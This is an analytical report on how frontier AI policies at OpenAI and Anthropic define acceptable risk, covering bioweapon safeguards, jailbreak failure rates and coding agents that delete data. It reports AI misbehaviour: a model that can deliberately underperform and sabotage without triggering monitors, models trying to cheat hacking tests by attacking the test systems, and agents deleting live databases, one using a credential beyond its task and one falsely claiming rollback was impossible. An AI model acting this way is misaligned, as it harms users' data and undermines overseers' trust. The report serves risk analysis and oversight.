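Persuasion reappeared a year later under the name "harmful manipulation". On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to show how it complies with California's new law on frontier AI and the European Union's code of practice. It kept the *Preparedness Framework* as the "foundation" of its own approach. The new policy covers the risks of cyberattack, weapons, loss of control and harmful manipulation, which OpenAI describes as the strategic distortion of human behaviour, including election interference and coordinated campaigns to sway public opinion.

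The two policies also define a large harm very differently. In the newer one, OpenAI includes any risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage in a single incident. The older policy requires thousands of casualties or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but not necessarily in one incident. Five thousand separate poisonings with one death each could therefore count as severe under the older definition without meeting the numerical test in the newer one. Influence campaigns also fit that test badly, because they may have no single incident.

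OpenAI describes manipulation in much less detail than the other three risks. Those have tables with three levels of ability and examples of each, although most of the loss-of-control levels are still exploratory. Manipulation has only a short paragraph, in which OpenAI also calls its approach "exploratory". OpenAI estimates the probability and severity of harm for the other three risks but is still working out how to assess manipulation. It thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing a model beforehand.

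Monitoring live traffic is a reasonable place to start with a cumulative harm. Influence operations need many messages and usually many accounts, so they leave patterns that investigators can find, and OpenAI can then close the accounts. However, OpenAI sees the requests but not the people who read the results. An operator can copy the text to another website, where OpenAI can't count the readers or correct what they believe. Monitoring also misses any campaign that nobody recognises as one. If a model slants its answers to ordinary users, there may be no suspicious account to close.

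Google DeepMind, by contrast, added a capability threshold for harmful manipulation to the third version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* in September 2025. A model reaches the threshold if people could misuse it to systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings, with additional expected harm on a severe scale. This wording suits cumulative harm because expected harm can build up over many conversations, even if no single one does serious damage. The threshold also gives DeepMind a reason to test for the ability before release. But the framework doesn't quantify "substantially" or "severe", so the company still has to judge whether a model has reached the threshold.

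Testing and monitoring serve different purposes, and OpenAI uses both for biological risks. A trial with a few thousand volunteers could show that a new model is much more persuasive than the last one, even if the trial could not predict an election. Investigators would then know to monitor the model more closely.

### Deciding that a risk is low enough

Even for the risks it tracks, OpenAI does not require a model to meet a numerical failure rate. Before release, OpenAI runs automated tests, each with a preset score that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the results and can ask for deeper studies, such as laboratory trials. If the model has reached a threshold, the group judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can act without the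 group. A board committee can review the decision, and the board can reverse it.

The framework therefore sets a numerical threshold for how bad an outcome must be, but no numerical limit on how likely it may be. An industrial risk matrix would specify both. OpenAI plans to choose a measure for each safeguard and a level it must reach, but the framework doesn't give those levels or explain how they combine into an overall risk.

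OpenAI's announcement of the new version, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), promised "stronger requirements" for what sufficiently minimising a risk means in practice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a LessWrong post, praises the clearer structure and the attention to misaligned models inside the company, but objects that the sections on safeguards give no level of assurance, "so the PF isn't much of a commitment". The criticism is fair as far as outsiders are concerned, because two careful people could disagree about whether the same evidence is sufficient, and the framework would not help them settle it.

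### The first model at the Critical level

In 2026, OpenAI had to apply this judgement to a much more dangerous model. On 7 August, *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in its unreleased model Astra. By 1 September, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the threshold. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), the model had found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them into an attack that took control of the computer when the browser opened a file.

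Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI was to halt further development at this level until it had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. On 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said the company would "evolve" the framework. OpenAI had stopped some training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer, partly because of a separate incident in which AI agents taking a hacking test had broken into another company's systems. Smaller-scale work continued under stricter controls, so it is debatable whether this was the halt that the framework described.

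The release followed on 3 September with the thresholds unchanged. OpenAI repeated the 2025 definition of Critical cyber ability almost word for word and said that Astra's safeguards sufficiently minimised the risk. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published for the next release on 17 November, still covers the same three categories. OpenAI has changed its practices more than its list of categories. It now isolates risky experiments more strictly and monitors Astra whenever the model uses tools.

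OpenAI tested Astra's safeguards with a set of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, up from 59% for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The improvement is large, but 8.5% of the requests still got past the safeguards. If each attempt independently had that chance of success, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once.

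Refusals are only one layer of OpenAI's safeguards, however. OpenAI also uses programs that scan for misuse, stricter rules for suspicious accounts, and limits on who can use the most advanced cyber abilities. The section on industrial standards described a safeguard that could fail only once in 100,000 attempts. If refusals let through 8.5%, the other layers together could miss no more than one in 8,500 of the requests that reach them to match that rate. Outsiders can't tell whether they do that well, because OpenAI hasn't published a target or a failure rate for the layers combined.

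Another test gave the models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the systems around the test. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of runs without the usual safeguards, and Astra never did. The strength of Astra's result as evidence depends on the number of runs. A hundred runs without an attempt would support an upper limit of about 3% on its rate of attempts, and 10,000 would support 0.03%, provided the runs were independent and Astra did not recognise the test.

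OpenAI's own results make that last condition uncertain. Its *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. It also reports that, when instructed to, Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being caught, and could sometimes carry out sabotage without triggering the company's monitors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, notes that the November version showed more signs of recognising tests and was better at evading some of this monitoring. Mowshowitz credits OpenAI with reporting these problems openly but doubts that its precautions would be enough "if it mattered most". Fewer flags are good evidence of progress against frequent mistakes, but weaker evidence about rare, deliberate ones, which a monitor is most likely to miss.

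### Should companies state an acceptable risk?

The alternative is a *risk threshold*, a stated limit on how likely a given harm may be. Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung compared the two approaches in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). They considered risk thresholds more principled, because society ultimately cares about limiting harm, but harder to apply, because nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. They recommended that companies choose a risk threshold, use it to help set capability thresholds, and then base decisions mainly on the capability thresholds.

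An invented example shows how this could work. Suppose a company decides that its model may add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of an attack that kills thousands of people. Suppose also that ten groups a year try to carry out such an attack, and that unrestricted help from the model would raise each group's chance of success from 0.1% to 1%. The added risk without safeguards is

10 × 0.009 = 0.09 a year,

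or about one attack every 11 years. To meet the limit, the safeguards may fail to stop the model's help in only

0.0001/0.09 ≈ 1 in 900 cases.

The same limit also determines the capability threshold. If the model's help raised each group's chance of success by no more than 1 in 100,000, ten groups would add at most 1 in 10,000 a year, and the company could meet its limit without the safeguards. OpenAI's High threshold for biology, "meaningful" help for novices, also sets the point at which safeguards are needed, but it is not based on such a calculation.

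Writing the calculation down exposes assumptions that a word like "sufficiently" would hide. If there are 100 groups instead of ten, the safeguards can fail in at most one of 9,000 cases. Critics can dispute the number of groups, and the company can look for better information. The same limit could also show whether a company is far more careful about one danger than another.

The objection is that the inputs are mostly guesses. Nobody has a reliable count of groups planning such attacks, and *Upper bounds on tolerable uncertainty and risk* raises the concern that a company under pressure to release a model can choose figures that give the answer it wants. A precise limit might also make a weak estimate look scientific, as can happen when software is assigned an unproven failure rate.

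The risk assessor writing for MIRI still asked for such numbers in 2025, as Littlewood and Strigini had done for software. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung thought regulators should ultimately set the limits, which would at least stop a company from choosing both the limit and the estimate.

OpenAI says in its newer policy that it already estimates the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattack and loss of control, which weakens the claim that such estimates are impossible. The policy includes neither those estimates nor the highest probability OpenAI would accept. If OpenAI published both as ranges, with the assumptions behind them, outsiders could see when its standard changes, though this would not prove that a model is safe.

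The 2025 framework lets OpenAI relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones. OpenAI must first confirm that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Because the framework has no published numerical limit, OpenAI could describe the risk as sufficiently minimised both before and after the change, and readers could not see whether the accepted risk had gone from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000.

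## Anthropic's safeguards against biological weapons

Anthropic has no published numerical limit. It justifies releasing models that might help someone make a biological weapon by arguing that its safeguards are strong enough.

A pandemic weapon is the clearest case of a one-shot catastrophic harm, because nobody can recall a virus once it is spreading from person to person. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on Anthropic's August risk assessment, the company thinks a novel pathogen could do at least ten times as much damage as COVID-19, though it considers human extinction from a pathogen alone implausible. Chemical weapons fall under the same policy, but they don't spread by themselves, so the worst chemical attack would be much smaller.

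### The two weapon thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since 8 July, has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

| | Known weapons | Novel weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Who benefits | People with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | A well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes |
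| What the model can do | Significantly help them make or obtain a weapon and use it | Replace a world-leading specialist, of whom there may be only hundreds |
| Possible damage | Catastrophic | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| What a developer should argue | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe | The same for well-resourced groups |

Anthropic calls for a "strong argument" in both cases, covering people who use the company's products and people who steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. For known weapons, the developer should show that its safeguards are hard to "reliably, sustainably circumvent". The argument therefore fails if an attacker can get forbidden answers whenever he likes, but not if he gets just one.

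This standard is a recommendation to the whole industry. Anthropic expects to meet it for known weapons but doesn't guarantee that it will, because attackers adapt. It promises to maintain its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, which include classifiers (separate programs that block dangerous requests and answers), rewards for outsiders who find weaknesses, and measures against theft of the model weights. For novel weapons, it promises protections that are at least as strong and cover a wider range of uses. Until February 2026, Anthropic had committed to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. It dropped that commitment, arguing that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful ones would set the pace of development.

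The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the assessment is adequate. They have no figure to compare it with, since the policy doesn't define "significantly more likely".

Anthropic also changed the wording of the higher threshold in May 2026. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the threshold used to cover models that could "significantly help" attackers and now covers those that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. Anthropic thinks its models may already provide significant help but do not meet the new definition. The company (Anthropic, 2026) said the change was meant to track the real threat more closely, which is plausible, because saving an expert some time is very different from replacing the expert. Mowshowitz finds the new scenario reasonable as the main one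 but worries about ignoring other routes to a weapon, and argues that a threshold works as a commitment only if the company honours it even when doing so seems unnecessary.

### From a request to a weapon

A harmful answer from a model doesn't cause a pandemic by itself. Someone capable and malicious has to ask for help, the request has to get past the safeguards, the help has to supply something that person lacked, and the weapon has to work. Let A be the number of capable malicious users who seek the model's help each year. Let s be the chance that one of them gets past the safeguards, u the chance that the help then makes the difference, and w the chance that the person goes on to build and release a working weapon. The expected number of attacks a year that the model makes possible is

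h = A × s × u × w,

so the highest permitted failure rate for the safeguards is

s = h/(A × u × w).

As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are 20 such users a year, the help makes the difference for 10% of them, and 5% of those succeed. Without safeguards, the model would lead to 0.1 attacks a year, or one a decade. If the company accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance of such an attack each year, the safeguards can fail against at most one attacker in 1,000.

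| Change to the example | Attacks a year without safeguards | Highest permitted s |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 200 capable malicious users instead of 20 | 1 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Help makes the difference for 50% instead of 10% | 0.5 | 1 in 5,000 |
| 0.1% complete a weapon instead of 5% | 0.002 | 1 in 20 |

A more capable model can raise both u and w, and publicity about its abilities might raise A. A safeguard that was good enough for last year's model may therefore be too weak for this year's, even if it works just as well.

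Multiplying averages can also hide most of the risk. Suppose two of the 20 attackers are highly skilled and get past the safeguards 1% of the time, while the other 18 never do. The average is still 1 in 1,000. Suppose also that half of the skilled attackers who get decisive help complete a weapon and none of the others can, which keeps the average at 5%. The true rate is then 2 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 1 in 1,000 a year, ten times the limit. The people most likely to defeat a safeguard may well be the people most likely to succeed in the laboratory, so a company should calculate the risk separately for each kind of attacker.

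Anthropic has published a rougher chain of estimates for novel weapons, which Mowshowitz relays. It puts the chance that a given group attempts such a weapon at 1% to 10%, the chance that the attempt succeeds at 1% to 10%, and the chance that someone then uses the weapon, deliberately or by accident, at 5% to 20% per decade. Multiplying these gives 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 500 per decade for a single group. Anthropic's overall range is 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which implies about ten groups.

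The ends of that range differ by a factor of 400. If they were equally likely to be right, the average would be about 1 in 100 per decade, because the low end contributes almost nothing. The high end is one catastrophe in 500 years, 20 times the rate at which offshore oil companies typically tolerate losing a main safety function. Anthropic nevertheless rates the risk as low, with substantial uncertainty. Mowshowitz thinks several of the inputs are too small, given how often states have pursued such weapons and pathogens have escaped by accident. He also points out that the chance of success depends on how much AI helps. The chain has no separate link for the safeguards, so nobody can use it to work out an acceptable failure rate for them.

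### What counts as a demand

The failure rate s is per campaign, meaning one attacker's whole effort to get help, which could involve many requests. A rate per request would be badly misleading. Suppose the 20 attackers send 1,000 requests each and the model receives 10 billion requests a year in total. Even if the safeguards let through every one of the attackers' requests, the failure rate would be only two in a million requests. As with the tank's shutdown function, only the rare dangerous cases count as demands, which here are attempts to get help with a weapon, because the billions of requests about recipes and spreadsheets don't test the safeguards.

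A campaign also makes sense as the unit because one answer may not give meaningful help with a biological weapon. Anthropic argues that such help takes repeated use over weeks, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's analysis on ai.rud.is. Mowshowitz agrees that sustained use is more dangerous but thinks some groups may be stuck on a single problem that one conversation could solve.

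This disagreement makes a large difference to how good the safeguards have to be. Let q be the chance that a dangerous request gets through, d the chance that a blocked request leads the company to identify the attacker and shut him out for good, and k the number of answers he needs. If the requests are independent, the chance that he gets all k answers first is

(q / (q + (1 − q)d))ᵏ.

With q at 10% and d at 5%, an attacker who needs one answer gets it 69% of the time. One who needs 20 answers gets them all in about one campaign in 1,700. A mediocre filter and reliable detection might therefore be enough if Anthropic is right about repeated use, but if Mowshowitz is right, the filter has to stop nearly every request.

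The weakest assumption behind the more reassuring figure is that success in getting each answer is independent of the others. A universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats a model's restrictions on almost any question, would make 20 answers almost as easy to get as one. Anthropic therefore searches for universal jailbreaks already in circulation and blocks those it finds.

Testing by campaign is also much slower than testing by request. By the rule for zero-failure tests, a company needs about 3,000 simulated campaigns without a success to support an upper limit of 1 in 1,000 on the failure rate. If each took one expert three weeks, the test would need about 170 years of work. Thirty campaigns are feasible, but if none succeeded, they would support only an upper limit of about 10%. The company has to support the rest of its argument with evidence about the other links.

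### Evidence on each link

Some people try to misuse models in this way. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of malicious activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. All but one of the misuse cases involved models less capable than its Fable and Mythos class. The cases show that A is above zero, but they can't put an upper limit on it, because they include only the people Anthropic caught.

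The evidence about s comes mostly from people Anthropic pays or invites to attack its safeguards. Mowshowitz infers from the August report that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, is much better at finding new jailbreaks than Anthropic's other sources. He doubts that even the institute is close to the best that attackers could do. If one team finds weaknesses that the others miss, there are probably others that no team has found.

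*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports the best experiment so far on the last two links, a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other only the internet. Both attempted tasks that together resemble part of the work of producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it, which is not a significant difference.

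The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most beginners into competent virologists. It is weaker evidence that the models gave no help, because so few people in either group finished. An approximate 95% interval, calculated from the counts, puts the AI group's success rate between about a fifth of the other group's rate and almost three times it. The researchers would have needed about 320 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. When they pooled the separate tasks, they estimated that AI raised the chance of success about 1.4-fold, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Mowshowitz is not very worried by an effect of that size, since AI speeds up most intellectual work, and would worry more about a tenfold effect or about people doing things they previously could not do at all.

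The age of the models is a more serious limit. The trial ran in the summer of 2025, and its models were more than half a year old when the results came out in February 2026. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* states that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and can give operational support on others. The trial's participants were also novices, while the threshold for novel weapons concerns well-funded teams with scientific training.

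In a RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) dispute a common reason for thinking that w is small. Many safety assessments assume that weapons work requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn at the bench and rarely write down. Brent and McKelvey argue that this assumption may create a false sense of security. One of their examples is a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His case shows that a determined person can sometimes do such work without a specialist's training, although one success is little evidence of how many others tried and failed, and making explosives is different from growing viruses. The danger comes mainly from exceptional beginners, and the trial measured typical ones.

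### Eleven months without classifiers

The chain also holds only if the safeguards are switched on. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors rate and test its models. The Next Web reports that about 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted them, but Anthropic acknowledged that many vendors' screening could not have stopped even the less sophisticated attackers in its threat model. Most of the contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models.

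Reliability engineers would call this a hidden failure. A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the record of what the classifiers would have flagged, so reviewers could not be alerted. Anthropic published its first risk report under its new policy in February 2026, while the gap was still open, and had not considered these platforms as a source of risk.

Anthropic later had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, check every message people had sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's teams and 378 from contractors hired to attack the models. Staff read the other 62 and a random 30 of the contractors' transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations could have had both harmful and legitimate uses. The company concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have increased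 real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short.

That conclusion is probably right, but the evidence is incomplete. Even with 30 clean transcripts out of 378, up to about one in ten of that group could be a problem. The contractors also averaged about 2,700 exchanges each, so a long project could be spread across many short conversations. Anthropic wants to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days because some weapons projects become visible only across many requests, according to ai.rud.is. Anthropic also said the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us".

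Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) rated the risk from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". In August, the company retrospectively raised its February rating to low because of the gap. Neither rating has a published numerical meaning.

Engineers would describe the gap by its contribution to the safeguard's unavailability, which is the probability that the safeguard is out of action when a demand arrives:

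unavailability = share of time × share of traffic.

The classifiers were missing for 11 of the 12 months to April 2026. Suppose, for illustration, that all of Anthropic's models together handled 100 billion exchanges while the gap was open. The affected platforms then carried 0.133% of the traffic, and the unavailability over the year was

(11/12) × 0.00133 ≈ 0.0012,

or about 1 in 820. In the invented example above, the safeguards could fail against only one attacker in 1,000. This one gap would have used up more than the entire allowance, even if the classifiers had caught everything everywhere else.

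Traffic is only a proxy for the share of attackers who used the unprotected platforms, which is what matters. If one capable malicious user in ten was among the contractors, the unavailability was about 9%. If none was, the gap did no harm. A company can't know that share in advance, but it can shorten the gap. If an automatic check had sent a harmless test message through every platform each day and confirmed that the classifiers blocked it, the gap might have lasted one day, and the unavailability would have been about 1 in 270,000. Such a check takes almost no work compared with making a classifier ten times more accurate.

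A separate failure on the same platforms came to light in April 2026, after an outside tip. A few contractors had gained unauthorised access to several models. One of these models, the highly capable Mythos Preview, was exposed for about two weeks without biological classifiers. Anthropic ended the access within 90 minutes of learning of it.

### General access and vetted access

According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights. Anyone can use Fable 5, which has the broader set of blocking classifiers. Mythos 5 has fewer, and Anthropic offers it by invitation through Project Glasswing, its programme for securing critical software. Because access differs, Anthropic can accept different safeguards for the same abilities.

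Strict classifiers cause cumulative harm by slowing medical research. Fable 5 passes requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to a less capable model, Opus 5, because the same knowledge can be used for medicine or weapons. Anthropic admits that this makes Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research and drug development, and plans to give trusted biologists access. The harm from slower research is harder to see than a pandemic, but it should still count in deciding how strict to make the classifiers.

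Anthropic already exempts some trusted users from classifiers after vetting them by hand. In 2024 it described this vetting as a "compensating control", based on whether the applicant was trustworthy and the proposed use beneficial. In the chain, classifiers reduce s, while vetting reduces A among exempt users.

Vetting has to be very reliable, because attackers have a reason to apply. Return to the invented example and suppose that one capable malicious person a year seeks an exemption, and that the company reserves a tenth of its yearly limit, or 1 in 100,000, for this route. If u is 10% and w is 5%, the vetting may miss at most

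0.00001/(0.1 × 0.05) = 1 in 500

malicious applicants. But professional biologists are more skilled than the average attacker. If w were 50% for them, the vetting could miss only one in 5,000, and no company receives enough malicious applications to measure such a rate. Vetted access is easier to defend if the company also keeps logs, limits each exemption to the work that the applicant described, and can withdraw it quickly. The contractor platforms had weak vetting and no classifiers at the same time, so neither safeguard could make up for the other.

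### The decision on Mythos 5.2

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it treated the model as reaching the threshold for known weapons. In November, it judged that the more capable Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the threshold for novel ones. Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed but doubted that such tests would reveal a step change in advance.

The risk can jump suddenly even if a model's individual skills improve steadily. For example, a project might have ten difficult steps that must all succeed. A team that has a 50% chance at each step with the model's help would complete the project about once in 1,000 attempts. At 80% per step it would succeed 11% of the time, and at 95% about 60% of the time. Scores on tests of single skills would improve only moderately from one model to the next, while the team's chance of completing the project rose about 600-fold.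 Such a jump is harder to track because the threshold depends on whether a model can replace a scarce specialist, which has to be judged over the whole project. Trials of whole projects are slow, and one on the scale of Hong and colleagues' could take longer than the interval between two models.

One response is to apply strong safeguards before tests show they are necessary. Anthropic partly does this, since Fable 5's classifiers cover large areas of biology although the company doesn't think the model has reached the higher threshold. Anthropic is further behind on protecting model weights. For models above that threshold, it recommends security roughly equal to the fourth of RAND's five levels, which is meant to withstand most operations by the most capable state hackers. Its current ASL-3 measures are designed to stop criminals, activists and corporate spies, and Anthropic says no frontier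 developer can yet stop the most sophisticated state attackers. A company can extend a classifier to new topics fairly quickly, but rebuilding its security takes much longer. If a model crossed the threshold before that security was ready and someone stole the weights, the thief could run the model without classifiers or account checks, and Anthropic could not get the stolen copy back.

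## Software agents that delete data

A deleted database may ruin only one company, whereas stolen model weights could endanger millions of people, but the company's loss can be just as permanent. Coding agents, programs in which a language model runs commands on a computer and acts on the results, have caused a number of data losses. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) examined reports of agent incidents from January 2025 to October 2026 and identified 72 that had caused harm in actual use. Data loss was the most common harm, with 32 cases. In 62 of the 72 incidents, nobody had attacked the agent. It ran into an ordinary hazard while working on its assigned task, such as a live database that it treated as a test copy.

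### Three deletions

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with an agent from Replit, which also hosts its customers' apps. He had spent nine days on a front end for a database of business contacts, according to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, and had then told the agent to freeze the code. Only written instructions prohibited changes, and the agent could still write to the live database. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent wiped the records of more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies. The agent also wrongly told Lemkin that a rollback would not work, but he recovered the data. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covers database changes.

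The engineer Alexey Grigorev described a second case in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, on his newsletter alexeyondata. In February 2026, he asked Anthropic's Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The agent used Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure and keeps a state file listing what it manages. Grigorev had left that file on his old computer, so Terraform began duplicating existing infrastructure. He stopped it, told the agent to delete only the duplicates, and copied the old files across. The agent unpacked them and loaded the old state file, which listed the live systems of his course platform, DataTalks.Club. It then proposed a command to delete everything on the list. Grigorev thought this "looked logical" and let it run.

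The command deleted two and a half years of students' work along with the automatic backups. AWS found a snapshot that Grigorev could not see in his account and restored the database 24 hours later. The agent had advised him to keep the new website separate from the course platform, but he combined them to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

The third case involved PocketOS, a small company that makes booking software for car rental firms. Its founder, Jer Crane, described the incident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*. In April 2026, an agent in the coding tool Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working on a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy for trying out changes. When a credential didn't match, the agent searched for another and found an access token in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses,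 but it also gave full control of the company's account at Railway, its hosting provider. The agent used it to delete the storage volume that held both the live database and the volume's backups.

Crane restored a three-month-old copy and spent the Saturday helping rental firms reconstruct bookings from payment records and emails, while their customers arrived to collect cars. Tom's Hardware reported in *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) that Railway then recovered the missing data, apparently in full. Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company keeps separate disaster backups off-site.

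All three agents had been given written instructions that should have prevented the deletion, and in all three cases the data survived somewhere the agent could not reach. But neither Grigorev nor Crane had arranged the surviving copy, and Railway could not tell Crane for more than 30 hours whether recovery was possible. Antipov (2026), in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), describes another case, in which a hobbyist's agent wiped all 22 tables of a live website because it had told a database tool to use the live database as scratch space. Backups restored only part of the content.

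### The same command with and without a backup

Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, measured how much the harm from a mistake depends on the agent's surroundings. They first used a script instead of an AI to make typical mistakes, such as deleting a table or changing every price, with up to 21 in each of four widely used database systems. Without preparation, 68 of the 80 combinations of mistake and database caused permanent loss, but none did with the minimum backup that each system's documentation describes. The test was favourable because the backup was recent and no customer had added data between the backup and the mistake.

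Default database settings can make a similar difference. When Kaya and colleagues gave the same tasks to agents running small language models, the agents destroyed protected records in 62 of 432 trials on Cassandra and 66 of 432 on MySQL. By default, Cassandra takes a snapshot before it empties or deletes a table, and those snapshots restored the records in all 62 trials. The 66 losses on MySQL were permanent. On a real server, MySQL's change log might have allowed some of them to be reversed, but the researchers had cleared it before each trial.

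Wang and colleagues instead varied the hazard in an offline reconstruction of the Replit incident. In one version, the test program recreated a table in the live database each time it ran, so an agent that ran the tests to check its own work would wipe 1,206 records. Current models did so in about half the sessions. In a second version, identical except that the tests used a temporary database, agents lost no records in 15 sessions. The experiment shows that an ordinary precaution by a developer can make the same action harmless, but it does not prove what happened to Lemkin, because the researchers had no access to Replit's logs.

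For the victim of a deletion, the cause may matter less than whether the backup works. In October 2026, the finished edit of a Swedish television season disappeared from a server a few weeks before broadcast. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* relayed a newspaper's report that an AI agent had deleted it. *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* (Priestley, 2026) reported that the broadcaster, TV4, denied this and blamed human error. Either way, the backup had failed, and the editors had to cut the whole season again from the raw footage.

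### Better backups or a better agent

Suppose a coding agent has 100,000 users who each have it run 200 commands a day, for a total of 20 million commands a day. If one command in 10 million destroys a user's data, two users a day lose data. If backups restore the data in 95% of cases, there is one permanent loss every ten days.

| Setup | Permanent losses | Average user's chance of one in a year |
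|---|---|---|
| No backups | 2 a day | 1 in 140 |
| Backups restore 60% of losses | 4 every 5 days | 1 in 340 |
| Backups restore 95% | 1 every 10 days | 1 in 2,700 |
| The same backups, but one error in five deletes them too | about 1 every 2 days | 1 in 570 |
| No backups, but an agent with a 20 times lower error rate | 1 every 10 days | 1 in 2,700 |

A developer could reach the same result by making the agent 20 times less likely to err, but that would be much harder to demonstrate. The permitted failure rate would be one in 200 million commands. By the rule for zero-failure tests, the developer would need about 600 million commands without a destructive error, as many as all 100,000 users run in a month. To show that backups fail in fewer than 5% of cases, the developer needs only 59 successful restorations in a row. The backup test is so much smaller because a backup, like the tank's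 shutdown valve, has to work only when something has gone wrong.

However, those 59 restorations have to resemble real accidents. A technician who restores a healthy backup doesn't learn how to recover from a deletion that also removes the backup, which happened to both Grigorev and Crane. In the trials by Kaya and colleagues, agents often deleted a backup table. With default settings, 392 trials ended in permanent loss, and in 215 of them only the backup was lost. Most of those 215 came from a task that told the agent to remove everything not on a list, and the list left out the backup. A useful drill would therefore start with the most destructive command that the agent's permissions allow.

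The 95% is also an average. Every backup might fail one time in 20, or 95,000 users might have perfect backups and 5,000 have none. The provider sees one permanent loss every ten days in both cases, but in the second, all the losses fall on the 5,000 users without backups, who each have a 1 in 140 chance of permanent loss every year. A provider that wants to protect its worst-off customers should look for accounts without a working backup before it tries to improve the average.

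Real recovery rates may be well below 95%. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) reviewed 207 incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or leaked files. Of those with a known outcome, 40% were at least partly unrecoverable. People are probably more likely to report a disaster than a file they quickly recovered, so the unrecoverable share of all deletions may be lower.

These harms are cumulative for society as a whole, even though some customers never recover. Two losses a day are enough for a provider to learn from. If the provider changed the agent and then saw no losses for two days, that would be fair evidence of an improvement, since it would happen only about 2% of the time if the loss rate had stayed the same. This assumes that losses are independent, which would not hold if a faulty update went to every copy of the agent. It also assumes that one agent can reach only one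 customer's data. If a cloud provider allowed an agent to delete every customer's volumes and off-site copies, that agent would need a target for one-shot harm.

### Measuring the reliability of agents

Benchmarks usually report how often an agent completes its tasks, but little about what happens when it fails. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the Replit deletion as one reason to measure more than task completion, and borrows four dimensions of reliability from safety engineering.

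*Consistency* is about whether an agent gets the same result each time it attempts a task, in a similar way and at a similar cost. For results, an agent with success rate p on a task scores (2p − 1)². An agent that succeeds in four out of five attempts scores only 0.36, while one that always fails scores 1, because its users at least know what to expect. *Robustness* compares the agent's accuracy under normal conditions with its accuracy when a tool breaks, a data format changes or someone rewords the request. *Predictability* is about whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results. *Safety*, in the paper's narrow sense, covers how often the agent breaks a rule, such as a ban on unauthorised changes, and how bad the consequences are:

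safety = 1 − (share of tasks with a violation) × (average severity of those violations).

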